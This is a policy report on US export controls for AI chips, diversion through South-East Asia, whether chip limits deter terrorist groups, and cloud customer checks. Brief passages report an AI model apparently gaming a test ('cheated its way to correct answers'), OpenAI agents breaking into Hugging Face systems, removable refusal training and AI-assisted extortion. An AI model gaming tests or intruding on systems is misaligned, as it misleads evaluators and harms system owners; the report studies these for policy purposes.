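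BIS was worried about chips going on to "entities and countries of concern". *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives China as the example. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains why South-East Asia, though not Brazil, came under suspicion. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips as BIS cut off sales to China. Companies were building data centres in those four countries to serve Chinese customers, and some chips were probably also going on to China.

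Washington had been considering something similar for more than a year. *US Reportedly Mulling Over AI Chip Export Curbs On Malaysia And Thailand* (Kamel, 2025) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commerce Department was drafting a rule for those two countries. The stated concern was chip smuggling to China.

If Chinese companies could buy chips directly, most of them would have little reason to buy through Malaysia, and BIS would lose most of its case for requiring licences there. Iranian or North Korean buyers could still use the same intermediaries, but BIS would be very unlikely to require a licence for nearly every sale to five sizeable economies for that reason alone.

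The exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or parent also suggests that BIS was concerned about the buyers' reliability. If BIS had wanted to limit AI computing power in Malaysia, it would have counted American data centres too, as the Diffusion Rule did when it capped the share of its computing power that a company could put in any one country. The exemption makes sense if BIS thinks American companies are less likely to resell the chips to China. It also happens to give American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

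BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. It says it will watch for such countries and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export rules or penalties on individual companies. This puts the five countries, and others that might join them, under pressure to help enforce a restriction that is mainly about China.

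The wider dangers that BIS lists include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Iran and North Korea could pose most of these dangers as easily as China, and the rule covers their companies too. But BIS describes the items on the list as military and intelligence activities, which are mostly carried out by states. In the earlier Diffusion Rule, BIS also wrote about non-state actors and untrained individuals.

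### The United Arab Emirates and the chip designers

The licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the best case for a chip rule having a reason that doesn't depend on China. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles) to A:5, a group of favoured partners. *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times, presented the change as an easing of sales, including sales of AI chips.

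Four months later, the November rule introduced a new licence requirement for chip sales to the UAE. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), sales involving only companies approved in advance are exempt. The UAE is not among the five countries that BIS describes as diversion risks.

The US government has long had two worries about the UAE. One was that G42, an Emirati AI company, had ties to Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, though G42 said it had ended them. The other is that Iranian businesses trade through Dubai, so a licence requirement for the UAE would be useful even if China could buy chips freely. Approving buyers in advance would help with either problem, so the exemption doesn't show which one BIS had in mind.

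The rule on chip designers has a clearer link to China. Most designers own no factory and rely on contract manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. BIS tells these manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip, and the November rule gives designers from many countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Holland & Knight singles out Israel, whose designers can't qualify as "authorized" under the new rule and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

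BIS first tightened these checks on manufacturers in January 2025, a few months after analysts found silicon made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors. An Israeli start-up now faces a rule that BIS wrote largely because a Chinese company had obtained chips it was not supposed to have.

### How many chips reach China

Diversion to China would be a poor reason for licences in five countries if it were rare. The best-known estimate is from a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, that would be nearly three times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country by default over three years.

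The estimates vary so widely because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Most of the evidence comes from press reports about particular sellers and orders, so any total depends on a guess about how much of the trade those reports missed. Even the lowest estimate would be enough chips for a serious AI company, and the highest would mean that a large number were getting past the controls.

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. It based this figure on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who had direct knowledge of the deals. The figure is a minimum for one short period, so it can't be compared directly with the estimate for 2024.

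Company accounts can also mislead. Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to Singapore because customers had their invoices sent there, but it shipped less than 2 per cent of its sales there. Anyone who read the 18 per cent as chips entering Singapore would greatly overestimate how many had gone missing.

Some of those closest to the trade denied that there was a problem. In July 2025 Taipei Times (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. Malaysia had said in March of that year that its own investigation had found no evidence of suspect shipments. Both had an interest in saying so, since Nvidia sells the chips and Malaysia wants the data centres. Huang's claim has also aged badly, because American prosecutors have since brought several large cases:

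- In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against four people in Florida over exports of Nvidia chips to China through third countries.
- In December 2025 it announced an operation against a network that it said had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with an American server maker. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from it and that many of them had gone on to China.

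WorldECR reports that Singapore had also charged three men with fraud after an American investigation into whether DeepSeek had evaded the controls. Singapore did not charge them with breaching American export rules, which it doesn't generally enforce.

China was the suspected destination in all these cases. That fits the view that the third-country rules are mainly about China, but it doesn't show that Iran and North Korea are getting no AI chips. American investigators have been looking for shipments to China, and investigators tend to find what they look for. A large trade is also easier to notice than a small one. Suppose a country imports 500,000 AI chips a year. If 100,000 go on to China, a fifth of its imports are missing from its data centres, and an analyst might notice the gap. If 2,000 go to Iran, the gap is 0.4 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary errors in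 the figures.

### If China could buy freely

According to the diversion argument, Washington can't separate its China policy from its third-country policy because chips move between countries. The argument applies both to the present system and to a system that exempted China from controls.

Chinese companies will pay more for a restricted chip than it costs in Malaysia, which gives someone in Malaysia a reason to resell it. If BIS controlled only direct sales to China, chips would reach China through other countries. A government that is serious about restricting China must therefore watch the countries that chips are likely to pass through. Its rules for those countries will serve to support the restriction on China, even though they look like rules about third states.

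If Washington exempted China, much of the reason for smuggling chips through Malaysia would disappear, but China itself could become the transit country. It borders Russia and North Korea and trades heavily with Iran. American officials would also find it much harder to check on a buyer in Shenzhen than on one in Kuala Lumpur.

Something like this has already happened with less advanced chips. The 2022 controls cut Russia off from many electronic parts, but Chinese companies could still buy most of them without a licence, and traders in mainland China and Hong Kong became a main route for Western-made chips into Russia.

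China could prevent much of this by controlling re-exports itself. It has had an export control law since 2020 and could require a permit to send AI chips on to particular countries. The January 2026 Federal Register rule already relies on Chinese buyers to screen remote users. A re-export control would need the Chinese government to enforce it and the US government to believe that it was being enforced.

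The argument that a short embargo list needs less policing than the present system is partly right. Nvidia and AMD have asked to sell millions of chips to China, and no plausible buyer in Iran or North Korea wants nearly that many. Without Chinese demand, there would be fewer smugglers and they would make much less money. BIS could probably drop the licence requirement for most buyers in the five countries and concentrate on suspicious ones. The small country allocations of the Diffusion Rule would also be hard to justify.

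But less smuggling wouldn't necessarily be easier to find. A weapons programme might need only a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and as the example of the 2,000 chips shows, trade statistics won't reveal a purchase that small. Officials would need information about particular buyers and their owners, so although they would have fewer cases, each would probably take more work. If China were exempt, they would also need that information from inside China, where most of the newly permitted chips would be.

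The same customs data can also serve both aims. A record of who bought a chip, where it went and who owns the buyer is as useful for finding an Iranian front company as for finding a Chinese one. In the week that the November rule took effect, US Treasury officials were in Singapore and Malaysia to warn the authorities about Iranian front companies, according to MarineLink's *US Treasury Urges Singapore, Malaysia of Compliance With Iran Sanctions* (2026). The officials were concerned with shipping, aviation and procurement networks rather than AI chips in particular, but they were asking for the same kind of scrutiny in two of the same countries. The United States would evidently have reasons to watch trade through both countries even if it had no dispute with China.

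Malaysia and Singapore both have measures that don't depend on who the final buyer is. Malaysia's own 2025 rule covers the export, transit and transhipment of advanced AI chips. The Malaysian trade ministry's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* tells companies to check first whether the product is on the list. In Singapore, a fraud charge depends on whether someone deceived the seller, so it would apply equally if the chips had been going to Iran. WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025) reports that the government had also warned companies not to use Singapore to get round other countries' chip controls.

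Sharing the data is harder than collecting it. If Malaysia gave Washington a full record of its chip trade, Washington could use it against Chinese companies as well as Iranian ones. Because Malaysia sells a great deal to China, it might prefer to report only shipments linked to the embargoed states. That would separate enforcement against those states from enforcement against China, but Malaysian officials would have to decide which shipments to report, and front companies exist to hide such links. Location checks built into the chips would reduce this problem for either aim, if they proved reliable.

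## Would chip controls stop a terrorist or criminal group?

Chip controls would make it hard for a terrorist or criminal group to train its own advanced AI model, but would do little to stop the group from using a model someone else had trained. Running a downloaded model would take fewer than twenty chips.

A group could also open an account with a company that offers a model online, and then it would need no AI chips of its own.

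### How much computing power a group would need

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 66 trillion trillion operations to train GPT-5 and that xAI used about 500 trillion trillion for Grok 4. It calls both estimates speculative. It estimates 5.8 trillion trillion for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026.

In training, an H100 usually runs at well under half of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 40 per cent of peak, it does about 34 million trillion operations a day. The table uses this rate for training and compares each cluster with the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 control on data centres.

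| Use | H100s needed | Share of the 12 million TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Train Grok 4 | About 146,000 for 100 days | 190 times |
| Train GPT-5 | About 19,000 for 100 days | 25 times |
| Train Kimi K2.5 | About 1,700 for 100 days | 2.2 times |
| Run GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model | 16 | 2 per cent |
| Use a model through a company's service | None | None |

The training figures cover one successful run and leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts. A group would also need data and engineers who can keep a large cluster running. The richest criminal organisations might be able to afford the chips, since 1,700 H100s at an assumed $25,000 each would cost a little over $40 million. But a cartel would have little reason to spend that much when it can download Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for free.

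The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive about that many H100s a year on easy terms. BIS was right that this was too few to train the most advanced models, but by this estimate it was enough to train a model that was among the strongest available to download a year later.

### Running a downloaded model

Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. To run one quickly, a group needs enough chip memory to hold those parameters. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) from the AI news digest Goniomma.

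*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a version that stores each parameter in 8 bits, apparently the same version Z.ai offers its customers. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 753 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a standard server with eight H100s. A group would need two of these servers, or one with eight H200s, which have more memory.

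The TPP of the eight-H100 server is

8 × 989 × 16 ≈ 127,000,

or about 1 per cent of the 12 million TPP threshold. An eight-H200 server has the same TPP. It would take 95 such servers to reach the threshold, so a group that ran an open-weight model for its own use would be far below any limit written for states and large companies.

Smaller models can run on consumer graphics cards, most of which fall below the main threshold in the chip rules. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for these cards match the performance of the best models within a year.

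Adapting a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, further training takes six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter in use. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters at a time, so training it further on 100 million tokens, roughly 800 books, would take about 24 million trillion operations. One H100 chip can do more than that in a day. The group would need more memory than one H100 has, but it would not need hundreds of chips.

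BIS could lower its threshold to 127,000 TPP, but the rule would then also cover every university department and start-up with a single server. The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to China would alone fill 425,000 eight-chip servers.

The existing ban on sales to designated terrorists covers even a single H100, but a group can evade it by using a front company or buying a second-hand server from a seller who doesn't check who the buyer is.

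### Using a company's model

Anyone can pay several hundred dollars to use AI models that perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, Chan writes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. Z.ai's coding subscriptions cost much less, starting at $12.60 a month when GLM-5.2 came out, according to the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

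Chip controls don't stop a terrorist or criminal group from using a model that an AI company hosts, because the chips stay with the company. But the company can see what its customers ask for, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Developers of open-weight models give up most of these powers when they publish the parameters. They can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training, and nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded.

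### How good the free models are

A group running its own copy of a free model would be using technology only months behind the best. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the strongest open-weight models had trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months.

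Hacking is the best-measured of the dangerous skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. It found that they lagged closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

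The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and had them attack simulated networks. One network required 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no defenders, so a model that did well there might fail against a company watching for intruders.

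A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released two months earlier, scored 57 per cent. In July, British and American government testers gave another Chinese model, Kimi K3, an overall hacking score of 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

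Z.ai narrowed the gap in August with its next model, GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic found the model produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning about open models.

Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it as the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, but level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its 13 attack scenarios but completed only three, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Qazinform's *Chinese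 AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations, though these may not have used the same scenarios.

### Why Chinese developers matter

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, scored 141. The Chinese government, unlike the US government, can order Z.ai or Moonshot to keep a model private.

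The companies can also decide for themselves who gets access to their models. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By October, anyone could download the model.

American controls on China may therefore help against terrorists and criminals indirectly. With more chips, Chinese developers could probably train stronger models, some of which would be free for anyone to download. The controls may delay such releases by some months, giving companies and governments more time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tools.

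The delay may be short, because Chinese developers have done well with less computing power. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and used an estimated one-eleventh or so as many training operations, yet it scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150. But any delay would give even someone who cared only about non-state actors a reason to keep the controls on China. Under the embargo draft discussed earlier, Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they liked, so everyone else might get better free models sooner.

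### Evidence of harm

AI could also help a group make a biological weapon, though the best experiment so far found no clear effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the trial was investigator-blinded.

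In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. That is about four people against five, far too few to tell a small benefit from none. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis by the same researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

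The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones might help more. It also tested novices, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist working for a terrorist group. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model can make a beginner competent in a laboratory just because it answers written biology questions well.

CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 has a similar limitation. The model answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

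The evidence on cybercrime is more direct. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. According to Anthropic, Claude helped the criminal break into networks, choose which data to take and write the ransom demands.

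This is Anthropic's account of its own product. It covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected, and it can't show how much the criminal would have achieved without AI. But the criminal used an online service and so needed no AI chips of their own. Anthropic could close the accounts, which it could not have done if the criminal had been running an open-weight model.

Cases involving open software are harder to interpret. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that uses a model to take a series of actions, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model. The attackers may also have been working for a state.

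Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week.

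### Can limits on materials work for AI?

Zheng Lefeng, whose essay appears in the same collection as Chan's, argues that governments cannot rely on "quantitative limits or material controls" to keep AI from non-state actors. Zheng says such controls worked for nuclear weapons because they made the critical materials hard to get. Governments also took responsibility for the companies and people under their jurisdiction, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI, by contrast, is cheap, has many civilian uses and is already widely available.

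A government can limit the number of nuclear bombs by guarding highly enriched uranium, because each bomb needs its own supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a second bomb needs about as much again. By contrast, Moonshot needed a large cluster to train Kimi K2.5 once, but anyone who downloads a copy needs only enough chips to run it.

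Zheng also warns against "comprehensive technology denial regimes". Washington is running something close to one against China, so heeding the warning would suit Beijing. That doesn't make the argument wrong, because a sixteen-chip cluster is hard to find either way.

But in the same essay, Zheng calls for restricting non-state actors' access to the most dangerous AI capabilities and their "enabling inputs", without saying what those inputs are. They could include chips, but also the materials for a biological weapon. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, suggests screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA. A biological attack needs physical materials even if the instructions come from a free model, so controlling those materials might do more to prevent one than controlling chips.

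The main reply to Zheng is that chip limits still affect what hostile states can do, and a group may depend on a state for shelter or supplies. A state with tens of thousands of AI chips could train a better model than the free ones, remove its safeguards and give it to a group it supports. It could also let the group use a large data centre that no outside company monitors. Neither a small group nor a state with only a few hundred chips could build such a model or data centre.

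The amount of computing power matters most when a group wants to run many attacks at once. The British institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks. If an eight-H200 server handles 5,000 tokens a second (a round assumption), an attempt that used all 100 million would take about five and a half hours. Running a thousand such attempts in a day would require about 230 servers, with a combined TPP of 29 million, well above the 12 million threshold. With one server, the same work would take about 230 days.

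The reply is therefore stronger about training better models and running large operations than about gaining access to an existing model. A state that only wanted to help a group run GLM-5.2 could give it two servers, which the state could probably spare even under a very strict import limit. The state could also steal the parameters of a closed model, as BIS feared when it wrote the Diffusion Rule, and so get an advanced model without the cluster needed to train it.

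A group might not need a state even for the thousand attempts. The institute estimated that one 100-million-token run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices, so a thousand would cost about $46,000. A criminal group could afford that, and could make the attempts if no provider noticed what it was doing.

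## Can cloud customer checks single out dangerous users without singling out Chinese ones?

Cloud customer checks can treat Chinese customers like everyone else as long as they only establish who customers are and whether they are on a list of banned parties. The checks stop being neutral when the provider has to turn a customer away because its parent company is in China. Both requirements are called "know your customer" (KYC), and the American rule of November 2026 imposes both.

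A neutral check can identify a customer by name, and sometimes the customer's owner, but it gives little evidence of what the customer wants the chips for.

### Finding out who the customer is

The first duty, to check customers' identities, began as a measure against foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could get the records through legal channels. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify who their customers are.

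The department published its proposed rule three years later, in January 2024. It would have required each provider to find out which of its customers were foreign and to collect their names, addresses, payment details, contact details and the internet addresses they used to reach their accounts. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of it or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duties. The proposal set no minimum size and covered even free trials. This part of it treated customers from all foreign countries alike, though it treated them differently from Americans.

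The proposal also required providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden had asked for these reports in his October 2023 order on AI, which set a provisional threshold of 100 trillion trillion training operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, that threshold would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, and training Kimi K2.5 took about one-seventeenth of the operations needed to reach it.

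A further provision could have singled out China. It would have let the Commerce Secretary order "special measures" that banned or set conditions on accounts held by a named foreign person or by anyone in a named country. The Secretary would first have had to find a link to malicious cyber activity. That condition applied to every country, but American officials had been accusing China of large-scale hacking for years, so China would have been an obvious candidate.

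The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which he did not revoke that day.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed checks on a narrower group of customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Under their scheme, cloud companies would identify customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change over time so that smaller projects stayed below it. They argued that rented computing power allows more precise control than chip sales do, because a provider can limit how much a customer gets and cut off access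 at any time.

Egan and Heim also wanted their scheme to close loopholes in the export controls, which in 2023 chiefly meant the controls on China, so the early proposals already mixed the two aims. The proposals differed more in whom they would have checked. The Commerce Department's rule would have required a foreign terrorist group renting 16 AI chips to identify itself, but the group would have been far too small to fall under Egan and Heim's scheme.

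### Refusing customers by headquarters

The second duty comes from section 744.24 of the export regulations, which BIS added in November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to supply AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, access to more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or to their foreign subsidiaries. National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips to exceed the threshold, compared with 758 H100s. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks are enough.

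Under the section, BIS reviews licence applications for such rentals case by case. Without a licence, the data centre has to refuse the customer or keep it below the threshold. Most direct chip sales to the same companies still face a presumption of denial, as Katten points out, so a Chinese company now has a better chance of getting permission to rent a large cluster abroad than to buy one.

The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not for how long. At the rate assumed earlier for training, 757 H100s would take about 225 days to do the estimated number of operations used to train Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company willing to wait that long could therefore train a model of that size on rented chips without anyone needing a licence under this section.

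BIS counts computing power across "linked data centers", separate sites networked to work as a single system. This stops a provider from splitting a large customer's computing between two of its own buildings. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether a provider must add separate customers together. Suppose eight unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from one data centre. Each has access to about 1.6 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. If BIS adds them up, the data centre needs a licence to serve eight small customers. If it doesn't, a large company might try to divide its order among several smaller companies.

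A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at both. Training one model across both sites would be slow, and connecting them well enough to make such training practical might turn them into linked data centres.

Under the section, a data centre may also need a licence if its customer is outside the restricted countries but trains models for a company from one of them, takes part in such training or provides models to that company. For example, if an Indian software company rents 1,000 H100s and supplies its model to a Chinese manufacturer, the data centre may need a licence.

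If a data centre won't answer a chip supplier's questions about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The questions cover ownership and control as well as headquarters, because a Chinese company might otherwise avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. A Dutch company with a small Chinese shareholder would therefore appear in the records even if it didn't need a licence.

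Some data centres may find it easier to turn away all Chinese customers than to track how many chips each one uses. Katten recommends that operators' contracts ban use by restricted-country companies and include rights to audit customers and suspend service. A provider that follows this advice could refuse a Chinese start-up that wants ten chips, even though BIS doesn't require it to. Banks have similarly turned away whole groups of customers when the penalties for serving the wrong customer were high and the profit from a small account was low.

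BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that decide which products or videos to show a user. The exception excludes systems that do anything else, such as generating text or images, and it requires the supplier to file a report with BIS. Katten warns that the exception seems to conflict with the rule's preamble, under which data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

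Data centres that already served large restricted customers when the rule appeared must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. BIS refers to data centres that provide a "significant" volume of computing power but doesn't define the word, so some operators may not know whether the deadline applies to them.

BIS also reinterpreted the older headquarters test for chip sales. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as claiming that the test always covered data centres where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power. That would include a Chinese company renting 60 of a site's 100 H100s, which is far below the new threshold. Many companies had believed such rentals were lawful, and BIS now says violators should report themselves. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from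 non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

None of this applies to data centres inside the United States because, according to National Law Review, chips installed there have not been exported. Under section 744.24, a provider needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company in a Finnish data centre, but not in one in Virginia. The proposed rule of 2024 would at least have made the provider in Virginia find out who the company was.

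### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS may lack the legal power to enforce all of this. Its earlier position was that the export rules did not cover rented computing power. It took that position in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule avoids this problem by regulating the chip. The export regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user. BIS says such a transfer occurs when a data centre starts serving a large Chinese customer, even though the chips don't move. This is a plausible reading of the definition, but it means that a company in Finland could need American permission to take on a customer.

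WilmerHale doubts that the rule's statutory basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, supports every part of the rule. BIS apparently thought it needed a new statute, since it had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025. He told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

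The House passed the bill in January 2026 (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*), but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule ten months later. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. It might still pass as part of the annual defence bill. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reported that some lawmakers wanted to add provisions from this and three other export-control bills to the defence bill, and GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that the defence bill will include new export controls of some kind.

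A company would struggle to challenge section 744.24 in court, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of government agencies. Even if a challenge succeeded and the government could no longer make a foreign data centre refuse Chinese customers, it could still require American providers to identify all their foreign customers. That identity duty comes from Executive Order 13984, which relies on a different statute, the emergency-powers law that also underlies most American sanctions.

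### Three customers

Suppose that a Finnish data centre with 2,000 H100s wants to buy more, and that Finland has adopted a rule like the American proposal of 2024 that requires data centres to identify every customer. The data centre must also check their names against lists of sanctioned persons. Three customers contact the data centre.

A retailer from Guangzhou wants 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, to recommend products to its shoppers. A consultancy registered in Cyprus, which is a front for a sanctioned armed group, wants 16 H100s, enough to run GLM-5.2. A third customer gives only an email address, offers to pay in cryptocurrency and wants eight H100s for a weekend.

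| Customer | Identity duty | Headquarters duty (section 744.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese retailer | Identified and served | Licence needed, unless the chips only run a recommender system |
| Front company | Refused if the check finds the real owner, otherwise served | No licence, at about 2 per cent of the threshold |
| Anonymous renter | Refused until it identifies itself | No licence, at about 1 per cent of the threshold |

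The headquarters duty affects only the retailer, the one customer whose identity and business the data centre can easily confirm. If the retailer adds a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions, it loses the recommender exception and the data centre needs a licence. The duty does not affect the front company. That is consistent with the main purpose of section 744.24, which is to slow Chinese AI development, but it makes the duty of very little use to a government worried about armed groups.

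The KYC questions attached to section 744.24 don't help much with small customers either. If the data centre can name the customers for 1,900 of its chips and show that none has a restricted owner, the other 100 can't add up to 12 million TPP, whoever is using them. The data centre could then reasonably tell its chip supplier that the threshold can't be reached, without learning who the anonymous renter is.

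The duty to check customers' identities is better at singling out dangerous users without singling out Chinese ones, mainly because of the sanctions lists. A provider that refuses customers because they are on a list treats Chinese and Finnish customers alike, provided the list is neutral. China wouldn't consider the American Entity List neutral, since it includes Huawei and many other Chinese companies. But it might accept the United Nations list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, because China sits on the committee that decides who goes on it.

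But an anonymous renter could be a student who values privacy. A cloud provider required to verify customers' identities would turn that student away, yet serve a front company with the right documents.

### Hidden owners and small rentals

A company's owner is easy to hide. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent about 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company without revealing its owner. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all, although international standards already required such checks. Many countries have tightened their rules since, so the figures may overstate the problem now, but cloud companies have far less practice at checking identities than the firms in the study.

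Knowing who a customer is may also not be enough to establish where its chips go. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times, BIS opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. American and Singaporean officials inspected its sites, and the Justice Department later took over the case. The case was still open in November 2026, and investigators were still trying to establish where the chips had gone, even though they knew who the customer was.

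Checks work better on large customers. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year. A provider can afford to spend weeks investigating a customer that large, and the customer has to show where its money comes from. The 16 chips that the front company wants would cost $768 a day, and few providers would do more than check names against a database for that sum.

A customer check can still be useful when it doesn't find the true owner. A front company has to supply documents, a bank account and a signatory, all of which investigators can follow up after an attack. Supplying false papers may also be a crime, which would let the police act before they can prove terrorism. These benefits depend on somebody keeping the records, and they come too late to prevent the first attack.

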